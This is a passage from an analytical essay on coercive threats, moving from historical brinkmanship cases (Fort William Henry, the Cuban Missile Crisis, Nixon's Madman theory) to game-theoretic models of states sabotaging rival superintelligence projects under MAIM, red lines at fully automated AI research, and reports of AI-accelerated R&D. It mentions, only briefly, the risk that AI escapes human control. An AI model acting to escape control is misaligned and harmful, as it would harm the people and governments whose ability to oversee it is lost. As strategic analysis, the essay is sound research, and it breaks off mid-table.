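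The threatener must also be able to reduce the risk once the rival complies. Pauly and McDermott (2023), in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, describe a case from 1757 in which the threatener couldn't. The French general Montcalm, besieging a British garrison at Fort William Henry in New York, warned that once his cannon opened fire, he might not be able to restrain his Indigenous allies. The British held out for another week before surrendering in return for safe passage. But plunder was the allies' only pay, and they felt that the French had cheated them of it, so they attacked the retreating British, causing dozens of casualties. Montcalm's limited control over his allies had made his warning plausible, but it also kept him from honoring his promise of safe passage.

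### The Cuban Missile Crisis

The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 is the best-known case of nuclear brinkmanship. *We haven't got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2023) combines a history of the crisis with a game-theoretic model of it.

American spy planes photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba on 14 and 15 October. For the first few days, President Kennedy's advisers seriously considered only air strikes and an invasion. His military chiefs wanted a massive air strike, and would rather have done nothing than attack only the missile sites. By 20 October most advisers preferred to begin with a naval blockade. Kennedy announced the blockade two days later and demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles.

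The blockade of Cuba suited brinkmanship well. It was unlikely to start a nuclear war immediately, but the longer it lasted, the more chances there were for something to go wrong. On the day it took effect, Kennedy thought the chance of war was 20 percent. Some accounts say he later put the chance at between one in three and even.

By 27 October the two leaders were losing control of events. A Soviet officer in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane after interpreting his orders more broadly than Moscow intended. Another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace. Cuban leader Fidel Castro ordered his forces to fire on American planes and refused a Soviet request to withdraw the order. At another point in the crisis, American air force general Curtis LeMay sent nuclear bombers past their usual turning points towards the Soviet Union without Kennedy's knowledge.

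A Soviet submarine near the blockade line was carrying a nuclear torpedo that the Americans didn't know about. In the best-known account, an officer named Vasili Arkhipov prevented its launch by refusing his consent. Dixit and colleagues also give a newer account, from the historian Serhii Plokhy. After the submarine surfaced at night, American planes dropped flares to photograph it. Its captain thought he was under attack, ordered an emergency dive and told the crew to prepare the torpedo. Arkhipov was still outside because a signal officer had got stuck in the conning tower with his searchlight. Arkhipov saw an American destroyer signal an apology, and the captain cancelled the order.

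Khrushchev announced on 28 October that he would withdraw the missiles. The theory predicts that the less resolute side will back down, but his withdrawal doesn't show that either leader was using the risk as a tool. After announcing the blockade, Kennedy seems to have kept choosing the mildest options. His civilian officials asked the navy to keep the line close to Cuba, which would give the Soviets more time to reconsider, and to let obviously non-military ships through. The navy mostly followed its standard procedures instead. The Presidium, the top Soviet decision-making body, had decided before Kennedy's speech that it would not let the crisis lead to war. It ordered the ships with the most sensitive cargoes to stop or turn back.

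Still, Kennedy could have reduced the risk further. He never seriously considered accepting the missiles, which would have ended the crisis. His advisers worried that a blockade without a deadline would let the Soviets stall. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, said "a plateau here is the most dangerous thing". On 27 October, Kennedy sent Khrushchev a letter that demanded an answer within 12 to 24 hours, while the air force prepared to attack early the following week. By Schelling's definition this was brinkmanship, because Kennedy deliberately increased a danger that he couldn't fully control.

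Some evidence also suggests that the level of risk affected Soviet bargaining. Khrushchev first offered to withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. After he saw that the navy was letting freighters through and that American newspapers were suggesting a compromise, he also asked the United States to remove its missiles from Turkey.

Kennedy agreed to both conditions, provided the part about Turkey stayed secret. This makes the crisis a poor example of one side simply frightening the other into surrender. Khrushchev also seems to have decided to withdraw before the letter reached him, so the ultimatum was probably not the main cause. The previous day's accidents, which nobody had planned as threats, may have mattered more.

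Dixit and colleagues model the crisis as a game of chicken that lasts thirteen days. On each day, either side can concede. If neither does, there is a chance of disaster, which rises from 1 percent on the first day to certainty on the last. The gain from winning and the loss from conceding are both 1. The loss from disaster can be anything from 0 to 10, and each side knows only its own. One leader in ten would therefore rather face disaster than concede.

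The leaders who fear disaster most concede early in this model, so those who remain are increasingly stubborn. In the last two days, the chance of a concession falls sharply just as the danger is growing fastest. The total probability of disaster is nearly 60 percent. Dixit and colleagues stress that they had to guess the model's inputs, so this figure does not measure how close the world came to war. The more useful result is that a long crisis tends to leave the most dangerous pair of opponents facing each other.

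Players in the model can only concede or hold on. They can't change the daily risk, so the model can't show whether Kennedy and Khrushchev were manipulating that risk or trying to reduce it. In reality, both leaders tried to make holding on less dangerous, with limited success.

Many of the people involved also misjudged the danger. Daniel Ellsberg, then a young government adviser, and his immediate superiors put the chance of war at between one in a thousand and one in a hundred. They thought the United States was so far ahead in nuclear weapons that Khrushchev had to back down. Ellsberg later decided that the much higher estimates of more senior officials had been correct. This kind of mistake weakens the threat without making it safer, because a rival is deterred by the risk it perceives. If the real risk is 30 percent but the rival believes it is 1 percent, the rival will carry on and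 both sides will be in danger for nothing.

### Who decides after an accident?

After a Soviet missile shot down a U-2 over Cuba, Kennedy still had to decide how to respond. An accident can make a nuclear war more likely, but someone usually has to make a decision before the war begins. If that person is rational and knows the war would be suicidal, it isn't obvious why the accident should frighten anyone.

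Powell raised this problem in 1985, arguing that if leaders stay in control of escalation and act rationally, limited attacks will remain limited and nothing will be left to chance. Pauly and McDermott reply that leaders can be unpredictable even when the choice to escalate remains theirs. A leader who is humiliated, furious or badly informed might make a decision they would have rejected a week earlier, and the opponent knows this. Pauly and McDermott suggest replacing Schelling's slope with a cliff that has a series of ledges. A climber who falls lands on the next ledge and can then try to climb back up or go further down.

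On this view, the risk of disaster is the chance of a serious incident multiplied by the chance that a leader would respond to it by starting a nuclear war. If the first is 20 percent and the second is 50 percent, the total risk is 10 percent. Better equipment and tighter procedures make an incident less likely. Pauly and McDermott want governments to make a nuclear response less likely too, for example by requiring more than one person to approve the use of nuclear weapons and by adding checks before anyone can carry out an order.

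Pauly and McDermott criticize Schelling for leaving people out of the theory, which is a little unfair. He listed panic and madness among the ways a war might start, and wrote about the emotional limits of officials making decisions under pressure. But he tended to treat these as events outside leaders' control, and Pauly and McDermott are right that a leader's own choice can be the uncertain part of a threat.

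Psychological research suggests that anger makes people more willing to take risks and more confident of winning, while fear makes them more cautious. People at the top of hierarchies also tend to overestimate their control over events. That overconfidence could make brinkmanship less effective as well as more dangerous, because a leader who feels in control will not be very frightened by a risk of losing control.

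Leaders also tend to think of their opponents as more united than they are, which could lead them to mistake an officer's unauthorized attack for a deliberate one. The Cuban crisis shows that they can make the opposite mistake. When Khrushchev's second letter asked for more than his first, Kennedy's advisers concluded that hard-liners were pressuring him or had even taken over. But the Presidium had approved both. General tendencies like these are little help in predicting what a particular leader will do. Pauly and McDermott use their historical cases as illustrations rather than as a test of how often emotions decide a crisis.

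It is hard to fake a loss of control convincingly. In 1969 President Nixon wanted North Vietnam to believe that he was so obsessed with communism that he might do anything to end the Vietnam War. He called this his "Madman theory". To support the act, he sent eighteen bombers armed with thermonuclear weapons to circle near Soviet airspace. North Vietnamese officials weren't convinced. One of them later explained that American troops were already leaving Vietnam, so Nixon had less force to threaten them with. The Soviet ambassador took Nixon's behaviour as a sign that he was not a strong leader.

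The operation still created a real risk of an accident. Untrained crews loaded some of the bombers, and two of the planes flew so close together that a classified report later called the operation unsafe. But the risk did not give Nixon the bargaining power he wanted. Even a more convincing performance might have failed, because North Vietnam would have doubted that giving in would protect it.

The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Todd Sechser doubt that leaders practise brinkmanship much, and write of a "brinkmanship myth", because leaders in a crisis usually try to stay in control. Pauly and McDermott answer that this is the wrong evidence, since leaders can try to stay in control and still face risks from accidents, subordinates and their own emotions. That is a good reason to think crises are dangerous, but it applies to almost any crisis. To show that the danger also gives a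 government bargaining power, researchers would need evidence that a rival noticed it and gave way because of it. Khrushchev may have given way for that reason in 1962, though he also got two concessions in return.

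## Does a threat of preventive sabotage need a commitment?

Binding oneself and sharing a risk are both ways to make a threat credible when a government would rather not carry it out. Nuclear retaliation is the extreme case of such a threat. Once the enemy's missiles have landed, a president can't save any cities by firing back, so the enemy may doubt that the president would do it. But a government that sabotages a rival's superintelligence project in time may save itself, so it may want to carry out the sabotage even if it has made no commitment.

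*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic paper, compares the AI race with a nuclear standoff. Suppose an attacker loses I by launching a nuclear first strike, which has a probability π of destroying the enemy's arsenal, a gain worth V. If the strike fails, the attacker loses a further D to retaliation. Striking is worthwhile only if V is greater than (I + (1 − π)D)/π. If I is 5 and D is 100, an attacker with an even chance of success would need to gain more than 110, and one with a one-in-ten chance would need more than 950. A well-protected arsenal therefore deters attacks for as long as it exists. The paper assumes that the winner of an AI race dominates the loser in every domain, so the loser has no second strike and can respond only before its rival finishes.

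### The condition

Let S be what a government would lose if its rival succeeded, e the chance that sabotage prevents that loss, and C the expected cost of sabotage to the government that carries it out. C includes diplomatic damage and any retaliation. A government that does nothing loses S. One that attacks loses C, and still has a 1 − e chance of losing S as well. It prefers to attack when C + (1 − e)S is less than S, which simplifies to:

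eS > C

Suppose S is 40, e is 0.6 and C is 15. Attacking would avert an expected loss of 24 but cause the government a loss of 15, so a government with complete discretion would attack. A rival that knows these numbers should believe the threat without a binding commitment.

The threat stops being credible if e falls or C rises enough. If sabotage has only a 0.2 chance of preventing the loss, it averts an expected loss of 8, while C is still 15. If e stays at 0.6 but the rival's promised retaliation raises C to 30, sabotage averts an expected loss of 24, which is again less than C. In both cases the government would do better to let the project go ahead, and the rival can work that out.

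Hendrycks and colleagues write that "states will act to disable threatening AI projects", which in effect predicts that the condition will hold. Their critics have disputed all three quantities.

### How much is there to lose?

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that the loss would be smaller than many people fear. Even a near-perfect missile defence, he argues, would leave an enemy other ways to deliver a nuclear weapon. A nuclear-armed state could respond to a threat to something vital by raising the risk of nuclear war, so a rival with artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most important tasks, would have only limited power to coerce it. If Fearon is right, China and the United States both have less reason to attack each other's AI projects than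 MAIM assumes.

But a government acts on the loss S that it expects, and its estimate may be wrong. In the same collection, the RAND political scientist Karl Mueller argues that stability depends more on leaders' beliefs about AGI than on what the technology can do.

Doubt about the danger reduces the incentive to attack. If the government in the example thought there was only an even chance that the rival's project would cause the loss of 40, sabotage would avert an expected loss of 12, which is less than its cost of 15. The government would need to be more than 62.5 percent sure of the danger for sabotage to be worth the cost. Rendall and colleagues point out that states have historically gone to war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, but a leader who thinks superintelligence is science fiction won't expect a rival to gain one from it.

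A government may also expect to catch up. Mueller suggests that China could be content to let American companies reach AGI first, because it expects to be better at putting the technology to use. Spying would then make more sense than sabotage, which would destroy research China hoped to copy. In a reply to critics of MAIM, a commenter writing as one of the paper's authors wrote that stealing a model is arguably a kind of maiming attack, because it narrows the gap between the two states. Theft also makes destroying the project less necessary.

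The leading state could try to reduce its rival's fear by promising not to abuse its advantage. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the MAIM literature, Delaney suggests that the United States could design its AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block any attempt to build a system without this safeguard. He doubts that it would accept such a strict constraint. Ordinary promises would do little to reassure the rival, because international pressure could no longer enforce them once the United States was dominant.

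### Can sabotage do more than delay?

David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that a threat needs capability, will, and potency. A threat is potent if the harm to the target outweighs what the target hopes to gain. He is most doubtful about capability. Developers monitor their models closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could return to an earlier version. AI hardware is spread across different sites and operators, so it is difficult to disable all of it. He concludes that sabotage would probably slow a project down without stopping it.

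Michael Mazarr, who wrote RAND's original critique of MAIM with Iskander Rehman and Mueller, says in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He adds that a state that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could prevent the attack.

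Hendrycks and Khoja think the targets are much more fragile. They argue that a powerful state could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years, and that protecting a project against every kind of attack would take enough time and effort to make the project less competitive. The two sides may be imagining different attacks, since halting all advanced AI work in a country requires reaching far more targets than disrupting its leading project.

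A delay can also be enough, depending on who gains from it. If a lead of a few months matters as much as MAIM's advocates think, then removing that lead matters just as much. Wildeford and Delaney estimated in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that China was only about six months behind the United States in the years up to 2025, so a six-month delay could let China catch up. It would help Russia much less, because Russia's AI programme is weak and would still be far behind when the delay ended. For China, then, e could be fairly high even if no American project ever shut down.

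Barnett and Scher ask whether a state could keep sabotaging the same rival. The answer could greatly change the calculation. Suppose a covert operation costs 3 and has a one-in-five chance of preventing the loss of 40. It averts an expected loss of 8, so it is worth doing. If the state could make up to five attempts, each with the same chance of success, and stopped once one succeeded, it would have about a 67 percent chance of preventing the loss. That is a higher chance than the single attack has in the original example, and the total expected cost would be only about 10. But the chance of success would probably not stay the same, because a competent victim would learn from each attack and improve its defences.

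### What if the rival threatens to hit back?

A state can try to deter sabotage as it would any other attack. Wildeford and Delaney call this the biggest problem for the credibility of MAIM. They note that the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might decide that they would rather risk American domination than a nuclear war. The United States could encourage that choice by committing itself in advance to "massive retaliation", while hardening its projects and making its progress hard to judge. They admit that this would be risky, but they don't think it is obviously riskier than MAIM without clear agreements about red lines and escalation.

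Hendrycks and Khoja's reply that MAIM "doesn't depend on retaliation" doesn't answer this objection, which is about retaliation by the victim. The victim's retaliation belongs in C whether or not the sabotage is preventive.

The victim's threat to retaliate has its own credibility problem, though, because bombing the saboteur won't rebuild the victim's ruined project. In the example, certain retaliation would raise the saboteur's loss from 15 to 30. If the saboteur saw only an even chance of retaliation, it would expect to lose 22.5, which is still less than the 24 it hopes to save. To deter sabotage, the victim has to convince the saboteur that the chance of retaliation is above 60 percent. This is the position Schelling worried about, in which a state may not want to carry out its threat, so the victim may need a commitment to deter sabotage even when its rival needs none to threaten it.

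Mueller says that retaliation will sometimes be in the victim's own interest, perhaps when it expects more attacks and thinks it can discourage them. But he doubts that retaliating in kind would be enough, because a state that is losing the race might gladly lose its own AI projects in exchange for crippling the leader's. The leader would have to threaten something worse, which is harder to believe. Governments can make such a threat more believable by staking their reputations on it or by putting data centres near populated areas, where an attack would be more likely to escalate. Hendrycks and his co-authors want to avoid putting data centres there.

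The victim also has to know whom to punish. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't need attribution. They could have gone further, because anonymity makes retaliation less likely and so makes the saboteur more willing to act. Mueller agrees that it is very difficult to use threats of retaliation to deter a state that expects to stay hidden. But he adds that attacks small enough to hide or deny may not do much damage.

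This suggests that e and C tend to rise together as a state moves up MAIM's escalation ladder. The covert operation that cost 3 was worth carrying out but worked only one time in five. An overt missile attack might have an 80 percent chance of success and an expected cost of 60, mostly from the risk of war. It would avert an expected loss of 32, so a government free to choose wouldn't launch it unless the potential loss were above 75. The steps a government would most readily take are the least likely to stop a determined rival. If better defences made covert sabotage impossible, as *Against racing to AGI* warns they might, only the less believable threats would remain.

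Customs and expectations also affect the consequences a saboteur would face. Wildeford and Delaney observe that people regard AI training as normal and missile attacks on data centres as unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as officials come to understand the danger, and they describe a bid for dominance as something close to an act of war. They note that MAD would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. A change in attitudes could greatly reduce the diplomatic backlash to sabotage, but it would do little to ease the fear that a nuclear-armed victim might retaliate.

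### When the rival races anyway

A rival may fully believe a threat and still ignore it. Suppose the rival would gain 10 if its project succeeded and lose only the project, worth 5, if it were sabotaged. If it expects a sabotage attempt with a 60 percent chance of success, racing gives it a 40 percent chance of gaining 10 and a 60 percent chance of losing 5. Racing is then worth 1 on average, compared with 0 for never starting, so the rival races and the other government carries out the threat.

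This is a bad result for the government that made the threat. It loses 15 by attacking and still has a 40 percent chance of losing another 40, for an expected loss of 31. Doing nothing would have been worse, with a loss of 40, but successful deterrence would have avoided any loss. Sabotage alone would deter this rival only if it succeeded more than two-thirds of the time.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr's objection describes a harsher case than this example, because the rival loses its project even if it complies. Giving up is then worth −5 instead of 0. Racing is still worth 1, so it is better by 6, and even sabotage that was certain to work would only make the two choices equally bad. This assumption is probably too pessimistic for a state that hasn't invested much yet, but it may be about right for one that has already built the data centres and is now under pressure to stop. This is one reason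 compellence is harder than deterrence.

Abecassis reaches a similar conclusion and worries about escalation. If sabotage can only delay a project, the harm may be too small to deter a state that hopes to dominate the world or fears that someone else will. The threatening state would then have to target assets unrelated to AI or threaten a wider war. This would shift MAIM from denial towards punishment, which strategists generally consider less stable. It would also bring back the credibility problem that preventive sabotage was supposed to avoid, because damaging a rival's other assets does not by itself stop its AI project.

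Abecassis is more optimistic because leaders are often risk-averse, and might turn down a gamble that is slightly favourable on average if they are likely to lose a huge investment. In the example, the rival's expected gain exceeds its expected loss by only 1, so it wouldn't take much caution to change its mind. Fear of losing the race could instead push it to take the gamble.

Hendrycks and Khoja count the rival's spending on defence as a benefit of the threat, but that spending can make racing more worthwhile for the rival. If the rival spends 2 on hardening its project and this cuts the chance of successful sabotage from 60 to 40 percent, racing is worth 2 instead of 1. The attack would still be barely worthwhile for the other government, since it would avert 16 at a cost of 15. Both sides would have spent more, and the project would be more likely to succeed.

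Their better argument is that threats aimed mainly at fully automated research could push the rival towards slower methods. Suppose slower research would be worth 3 to the rival if nobody attacked it. That is more than the rival can expect from racing, with or without the hardening, so it would choose the slower research. A threat too weak to make a state abandon AI might therefore still make it develop AI more cautiously. This works only if the rival trusts that its slower project will be safe from attack, and if others can tell the two kinds of research apart, which depends on where they draw the red line.

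### How likely is the whole chain?

Oscar Delaney, who helped write the earlier criticism, has tried to estimate the probability of the forecast. He assumes for simplicity that the United States is ahead and that China is the potential saboteur. He then divides the argument into three premises and multiplies his estimates for them to get about 25 percent.

| Premise | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
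| China expects a superintelligence held only by the United States to leave it almost powerless | about 70% |
| If so, China carries out attacks that delay American AI development by at least six months | about 60% |
| If both hold, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war | about 60% |

The estimate for China's fears is the highest because Delaney expects China to watch American progress closely and to have months or years to notice an acceleration. Those fears might be limited because many influential people in China doubt that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. He finds the strategic logic for attacks strong but thinks China could find it psychologically and institutionally difficult to begin them. If the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan, an attack on American data centres would seem less outlandish.

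He thinks the United States would back down because its public cares much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world. China might also make a deal easier by limiting its own AI work. But American hawks could portray a settlement as weakness, and officials might dismiss China's threats because it has issued so many "final warnings" without acting on them.

These estimates are one analyst's judgements. Delaney puts the probability that the first two premises hold at 42 percent, and by Delaney's definition this means China has delayed American AI by six months. The probability that this happens and the United States then gives way is 25 percent. That leaves about a 17 percent chance that China carries out damaging attacks and the United States refuses to back down. Some of those cases might end in a standoff or a renewed race, but they are also the cases in which a war would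 be most likely to start.

The definition also leaves out the best outcome for MAIM, in which the threat works and China never has to attack. Delaney recognises that the United States might decide not to race if it expected sabotage. He notes that the premises affect one another, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate. An American promise to retaliate would therefore lower his estimate for the second premise as well as the third.

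### Mutual sabotage as an equilibrium

The calculations so far have had one saboteur and one target, but either state could sabotage the other. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China as players in a series of games. The simplest is a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Both economies would grow most if the two states cooperated, but the dominant equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other.

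Any Prisoner's Dilemma gets this result from the order of the payoffs. Each player's best outcome is to sabotage a rival that holds back, and its worst is to hold back while the rival sabotages it. Mutual restraint is better for both than mutual sabotage. These invented numbers, with the American payoff first, have that order:

| | China holds back | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
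| **United States sabotages** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 4 from sabotage and 3 from restraint. If China sabotages, the United States gets 1 from sabotage and 0 from restraint. The United States therefore does better by sabotaging in both cases. The same is true for China, so both sabotage and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back.

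The result holds only if sabotage does little harm to the saboteur. If retaliation or diplomatic damage lowered each saboteur's payoff by another 2, sabotage would yield 2 against a rival that held back and −1 against one that also sabotaged. Restraint would then be better in both cases. The dispute over counter-threats is therefore also about whether this game is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Root then adds repeated play, preemptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that an AI breakthrough might produce, and finds that each makes competition and instability worse. Repetition often helps players cooperate instead, because each can punish a betrayal by refusing to cooperate from then on. With the payoffs above, that threat can sustain mutual restraint if players value the next round at least a third as much as the present one. But if a wonder weapon raised the reward for sabotaging a trusting rival from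 4 to 10, they would have to value the next round at least 78 percent as much. A player that expected the weapon to end the contest might hardly value the next round at all.

The last of Root's models adds the growing dangers of misuse, loss of control and the spread of AI to other groups. Cooperation becomes possible again because these dangers harm both countries, so both have more to gain from limiting them together.

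In the one-shot game, neither government needs a commitment to make its threat of sabotage believable, because each wants to sabotage the other's project no matter what the other does. For the same reason, the threat doesn't deter racing, since a country that stopped would be sabotaged anyway. The two governments lack a way to commit themselves to restraint, which would let each trust the other to leave a compliant project alone.

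### Where a commitment helps

Whether a commitment to sabotage is useful depends on whether the government would attack without one and whether the rival would give up if it were sure of an attack. The table holds S at 40, the rival's prize at 10 and its project at 5, and a rival that never starts gets 0.

| Chance sabotage works | Cost of sabotage | Would a free government attack? | Would a certain attack deter the rival? | Effect of a commitment |
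|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15 | Yes | Yes | Redundant if the rival knows the numbers |
| 80% | 40 | No | Yes | Makes the threat work |
| 60% | 15 | Yes | No | None, since the attack happens anyway |
| 60% | 40 | No | No | Forces the government into a losing attack |

A commitment is most valuable when sabotage is effective but would harm the government too much for it to act willingly, as an overt attack on a nuclear power's data centres might. If the rival then miscalculates and races anyway, the government will lose 48 on average by keeping its word, compared with 40 if it did nothing.

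Even when the government would attack willingly, the rival may not realise it. In the first case in the table, the rival will be deterred from racing only if it thinks an attack is more than 83 percent likely. If it believes sabotage would cost the government 40, when the real cost is 15, it will expect no attack. The government could correct this mistake with a commitment, but something less drastic might be enough, such as a costly signal or a small act of sabotage that shows what it can do. The risk of such mistakes supports Hendrycks and Khoja's emphasis on communication.

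Better communication wouldn't help in the third case, because the rival already understands the threat and has decided to accept the risk. The government would have to add a punishment. With these numbers, a loss of slightly more than 1 would be enough if the rival were sure to suffer it. But once the rival had gone ahead, the punishment wouldn't stop the project and might provoke a wider conflict, so a government free to choose might sabotage the project without punishing the rival. The government would therefore need to commit itself to the punishment, even though it needed no commitment for the sabotage.

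## Must the red line be fixed in advance?

A government that commits itself to a response has to decide what will trigger it. Otherwise it can keep its promise without ever acting. Schelling advised leaving "as little room as possible for judgment or discretion" in carrying out a threat. If the limit is vague, both sides will prefer to conclude that nobody has crossed it.

### What makes a line hold

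Schelling wanted threats to apply to visible acts, because intentions are too easy to dispute. This can mean forbidding something that does no harm in itself. For example, a law can punish people for carrying weapons, because it is easier to prove that they carried them than what they meant to do with them.

Rivals also have to recognise the line without much discussion. Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), a set of excerpts from *Arms and Influence*, includes Schelling's example of poison gas, which armies did not use against each other in the Second World War. "No gas" is a simple rule because it avoids the questions that "some gas" raises about how much, where and against whom. Nuclear weapons raise the same problem, since it is hard to say why ten would be acceptable but eleven would not.

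In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling proposed a test in which several people separately write down a limit on the use of nuclear weapons and win a prize only if they all write the same one. He predicted that anyone who chose a complicated limit would match few others, if any. Enemies who can't negotiate openly face much the same task. Even an arbitrary line can pass the test if it is already on everyone's map, like a river or a line of latitude.

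Lines that fail this test invite salami tactics, in which the rival advances gradually, like Schelling's child who wades a little deeper each time. If the threatener can retaliate only on a large scale, which Schelling called "the large economy size", no single step is dramatic enough to justify retaliation. The rival can also probe, for example by flying across a border and calling the flight an accident if anyone objects. If nobody does, it flies again and soon has a precedent.

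Schelling's advice to break a large threat into smaller ones applies here too. For example, a man who wants to kick a dog should face a modest punishment for each step he takes towards it. But this works only if the rival can recognise each punishment. In 1950 the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan said it would give more aid to countries with sound economic policies and less to the others. It had never settled how much each country would have received otherwise, so nobody could check afterwards whether it had followed through. Covert sabotage has the same weakness, because training runs also fail for ordinary reasons. A developer might not realise that a failed run was a punishment, let alone what it was for.

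### The line at fully automated research

Hendrycks has proposed a red line at fully automated AI research. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish this from today's research, in which AI assists human scientists. They agree with critics that a threshold as vague as "AGI" would not shape a rival's expectations. In theory, "no research without humans" has some of the simplicity of "no gas" as a limit on the use of poison gas in war.

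MIRI's David Abecassis objects that this line is about as late as a line could be. Once AI systems can do all the research, a state might be close to a decisive weapon, and its rivals would have to notice and respond almost at once. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from full automation to superintelligence at months to years. Abecassis also objects that states will approach the line gradually, because AI's help to researchers increases smoothly. Delaney describes a similar problem with hardware, where the United States could keep adding chips and enlarging its training runs without ever giving China a clear occasion to intervene.

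This gradual approach was well under way by late 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company was delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. Its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter, on average, as they had from 2021 to 2025. It added that no AI could yet design and develop its own successor without people, but that this might happen sooner than most institutions were prepared for. ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reported in September that leading laboratories thought this was near.

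Shipping more code doesn't necessarily mean making faster progress. METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, tried to measure progress more directly in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks examining the company's data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI.

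The estimate is rough. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. But METR found nothing that would obviously stop the pace from increasing further. Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation would put superintelligence less than a year away if the acceleration compounded.

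Anthropic had set its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra explains that the company would meet it when progress was twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automation could plausibly explain the increase. In its filing to go public, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thought Anthropic had already passed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had earlier, in July, posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it "plausible" that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

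MAIM's proposed line is further off, since people were still involved in the research. But the episode shows how hard it is to tell when a gradual process has crossed a line. METR saw a great deal of confidential evidence, and Anthropic removed most of the best of it from the public version. METR reported that much of the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about how to put it together. A foreign intelligence service might steal documents that METR never saw, but it would still have to interpret them. The task is also getting harder. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

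The word "fully" also creates a loophole. A laboratory whose AI systems did nearly all the research could keep a few people to approve major decisions. It might then work many times faster than before without technically crossing the line. A rival that waited for full automation could act too late, and one that attacked earlier would have to explain why 95 percent automation was intolerable when 90 percent had not been.

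### Would an earlier line work better?

A government could draw the line at dangerous capabilities, before anyone uses them to automate research. Abecassis doubts that this would help much. A model built to be better at programming will probably also be better at AI research, so much ordinary progress would cross the line. Developers also can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they often find ways to make a model more capable after training.

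Abecassis would prefer to draw the line at producing advanced chips, or at concentrating large numbers of them in data centres. This follows Schelling's advice to forbid carrying the weapon. Chip factories and large data centres are much easier to see than research methods, and stopping a rival at this stage would leave time to correct mistakes. Abecassis accepts that such a line would also delay some of the benefits of advanced AI, since the aim would be to prevent its development altogether.

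Such a line has its own difficulties. The factories and data centres already exist, so the threat would have to compel states to give something up. If the line limited the number of chips in one place, a rival could always ask why slightly more would be so dangerous. A complete ban would be simpler, but few governments would believe that a rival would risk war over one more chip factory, which is a small danger compared with superintelligence.

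Abecassis also finds MAIM's monitoring plan circular. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections, but the threat requires a red line that the threatener can monitor, which may itself require inspections. Espionage could break the circle if it supported a crude line that inspections later refined, and Hendrycks and Khoja expect something like this. The danger is that governments would be relying on the crude line when they knew least about each other.

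Jason Ross Arnold thinks they would know very little. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he argues that counting chips, computing power and data centres could miss advances in algorithms, model design and the efficient use of data. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials and developers with R1, a model that had needed much less money and infrastructure than its American competitors. Abecassis's alternative has the same problem. If better algorithms let a rival do more with the same chips, a fixed limit on chips would allow more capable systems every year. The government would have to keep lowering the limit, and each change would reopen the argument about where it should be.

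Arnold adds that a breakthrough could come faster than spies can report it, and that at least a dozen American laboratories, some with several sites, are working on frontier models. Spying can itself cause alarm, because a state that learns enough to monitor a project may also learn enough to copy it. The project's owner has good reason to spread false information that makes the project look less advanced.

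These problems could lead to mistakes in either direction. The United States might attack a Chinese chip stockpile meant for a national cloud computing service, mistaking it for part of a superintelligence project. Or it might miss a new kind of model and do nothing. Hendrycks and Khoja count poor visibility among the dangers of any race to superintelligence. A state can fear a project it can barely see, but that doesn't make the line easier to enforce, because the state can't punish a violation it hasn't detected.

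### When every delay makes sense

Even a government that is willing to attack may keep putting it off. In the previous section's example, where a commitment seemed redundant, sabotage has an 80 percent chance of success. The government loses 15 by attempting it and would lose 40 if the rival succeeded. Its expected loss from attacking is therefore 23, which is 15 plus a one-in-five chance of losing another 40. The rival would gain 10 from success and lose 5 if sabotaged.

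The earlier comparison assumed that the government had to attack at once or never. Suppose it can decide again every month. In each month that it waits, there is a 10 percent chance that the two sides settle the dispute, with no gain or loss to either. The chance that the project moves beyond the reach of sabotage is 3 percent in the first month and rises by three percentage points a month.

| Month | Chance that the project gets out of reach | Expected loss from attacking now | Expected loss from waiting a month, then attacking |
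|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 23 | 21.2 |
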